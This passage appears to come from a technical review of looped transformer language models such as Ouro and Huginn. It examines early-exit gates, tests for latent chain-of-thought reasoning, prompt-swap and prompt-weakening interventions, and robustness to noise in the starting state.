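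*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* counts a gate as firing when e_t rises above 0.5 and stays there. This is stricter than the model's own rule, which stops when the sum of q_t reaches a threshold. The paper reports average q_t values of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for Ouro 2.6B. For a token with exactly these values, the sum reaches 0.51 after the third iteration, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop the model there. But e_3 is only 0.34/0.83 = 0.41, so the gate has not fired by the stricter definition.

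The gate's average firing iterations were between 4.7 and 5.9, where it probably had no training. Training used four iterations, and the fourth receives the remaining probability, so the gate's own value there is never used. The gate's goal also differs from detecting when the top token is fixed. Part of its training teaches it to predict whether another iteration would lower the loss, which can keep falling after the top token is fixed because the model can become more confident in a correct token.

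Popescu and colleagues used the model's own rule and compared the gates with simple alternatives, such as stopping when the model is confident enough or when the direction of its state has almost stopped changing. The table gives Ouro 1.4B's accuracy in percent, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

| Benchmark | All four iterations | Learned gate | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
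| ARC-Easy | 84.0 | 82.4 (2.53) | 82.8 (2.98) |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.2 | 59.5 (2.65) | 59.7 (2.86) |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.6 | 75.1 (3.23) | 75.4 (3.31) |
| OpenBookQA | 43.0 | 42.0 (2.80) | 39.4 (2.01) |

Stopping early saved roughly a fifth to a half of the iterations but always reduced accuracy. The loss was small when the model averaged at least about two and a half iterations, but reached 3.6 points when it averaged only two. So the later iterations contribute to Ouro's answers, though much less than the first ones. In a larger comparison of two models on six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer iterations in seven. It did both in only three, and many of the differences were small and came from single runs.

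Results from the arithmetic networks suggest that a gate can do more harm during training than when it chooses where to stop. The gate's probabilities also weight the loss at each iteration, so they determine which iterations are trained to give good answers. One network trained with a gate reached only 76 percent accuracy even after all six iterations, while one trained with fixed loss weights reached 100 percent. Popescu and colleagues then froze both kinds of network and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on the network trained with fixed loss weights but did not improve the other, so the problem was in its states rather than its gate. Popescu and colleagues did not retrain Ouro, so it is unclear whether its gate had the same effect.

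### Looking for a chain of thought in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn does better on reasoning benchmarks with more iterations, sometimes dramatically. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models and reports that they match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. It attributes this to using knowledge better rather than storing more of it. Neither result shows whether the models reason step by step in their latent states.

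Lu and colleagues looked for such a chain in Huginn. They told the model to answer problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 without writing anything else, and tracked how highly each iteration ranked the intermediate result, 6, and the final one, 7. Both rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the final result mostly ahead, whereas a model that worked through the steps in order should rank the intermediate result highly first. In most examples the intermediate result overtook the final one at around iteration 6. The model may have been rechecking the answer, but the researchers did not investigate this further.

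The test covered only the 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Huginn may have memorized the answers to such small sums. The test would also miss an intermediate result stored at another token's position or in a form that does not decode to a digit. Lu and colleagues accept that a latent chain of thought may exist, and suggest activation patching as a better test.

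Their accuracy results are stronger evidence. Without writing out its reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1 percent of the GSM8K word problems after 4 iterations, 4.9 percent after 32 and 4.6 percent after 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 24.9 percent under strict marking and 38.1 percent under more lenient marking. Extra iterations therefore did not replace written steps in this model. They can still make each written step more reliable, which would reconcile these results with the gains that Geiping and colleagues report.

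For simple facts, Huginn's answer appears early and persists. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that when the model was prompted for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third of 16 iterations and remained so until the end. In one intervention to test how the model keeps such an answer, the researchers reduced the strength of the injected prompt partway through the run. At a quarter of normal strength or less, none of the eight prompts still produced the original next token, even when the change affected only the last four iterations. At three quarters strength, almost all of them did.

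The other intervention replaced the injected prompt with one that differed in a single word. Huginn's output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where the swap came after most of the iterations. Swapping the prompt is the same as starting the new prompt from the old prompt's latent state, so Huginn also passed a test of path independence like the one Bansal and colleagues used on mazes.

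Huginn therefore recomputes the answer from the prompt at each iteration rather than preserving it in its state. This qualifies the idea that the late iterations do nothing, since a faulty one can destroy an answer that was readable many iterations earlier. On such easy questions, though, the model could have stopped at that earlier point. The swap is the more convincing of the two tests, because the other cuts the prompt to a quarter of its normal strength, which is unlike anything in the model's training.

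### Noise in the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on the starting state by adding random noise to that state and comparing the resulting answers with those from a normal run. They measured the noise relative to the state, so noise of size 4 is four times as long as the state vector. Similarity between the answers ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

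| Model | Size 1 | Size 4 | Size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.48 | at most 0.04 | – |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0.59 | 0.00 | – |
| LoopUS | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parcae | – | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Huginn | – | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | – | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With noise of size 4, Ouro and LoopUS produced broken text or fluent text about something else, such as mathematics or Python. The three models with input injection stayed on the subject about as often as before, even with noise of size 50. The size of the noise made almost no difference for Huginn and the retrofitted OLMo-2, as one would expect if they can start from any random state.

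The answers were not identical, however, so these models are only approximately path independent. If two starting states led to exactly the same end state for every token, the text would be identical. A tiny difference between end states can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and every later token then follows different text.

This also makes the paper's measurements of the latent states hard to interpret. The distance between the noisy and the normal state shrank by only 2 to 3 percent in Parcae and 3 to 7 percent in Huginn from the first iteration to the last. Such a small change hardly supports the paper's comparison of these models to fixed-point solvers. It isn't evidence of path dependence either, because once the two answers differ, the states being compared are for different texts.

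The noise also tested different things in the two groups of models. In Ouro and LoopUS, it damaged the only copy of the question, while in the three models with input injection it only changed an initial state that was already random. (In the main text, the noise affects only the last position of the prompt, but the appendix defines it over all positions, which fits better with models losing the whole question.) A fair comparison would add noise to the injected prompt. Huginn's failure when its prompt was weakened suggests that it would be much less robust in that test.
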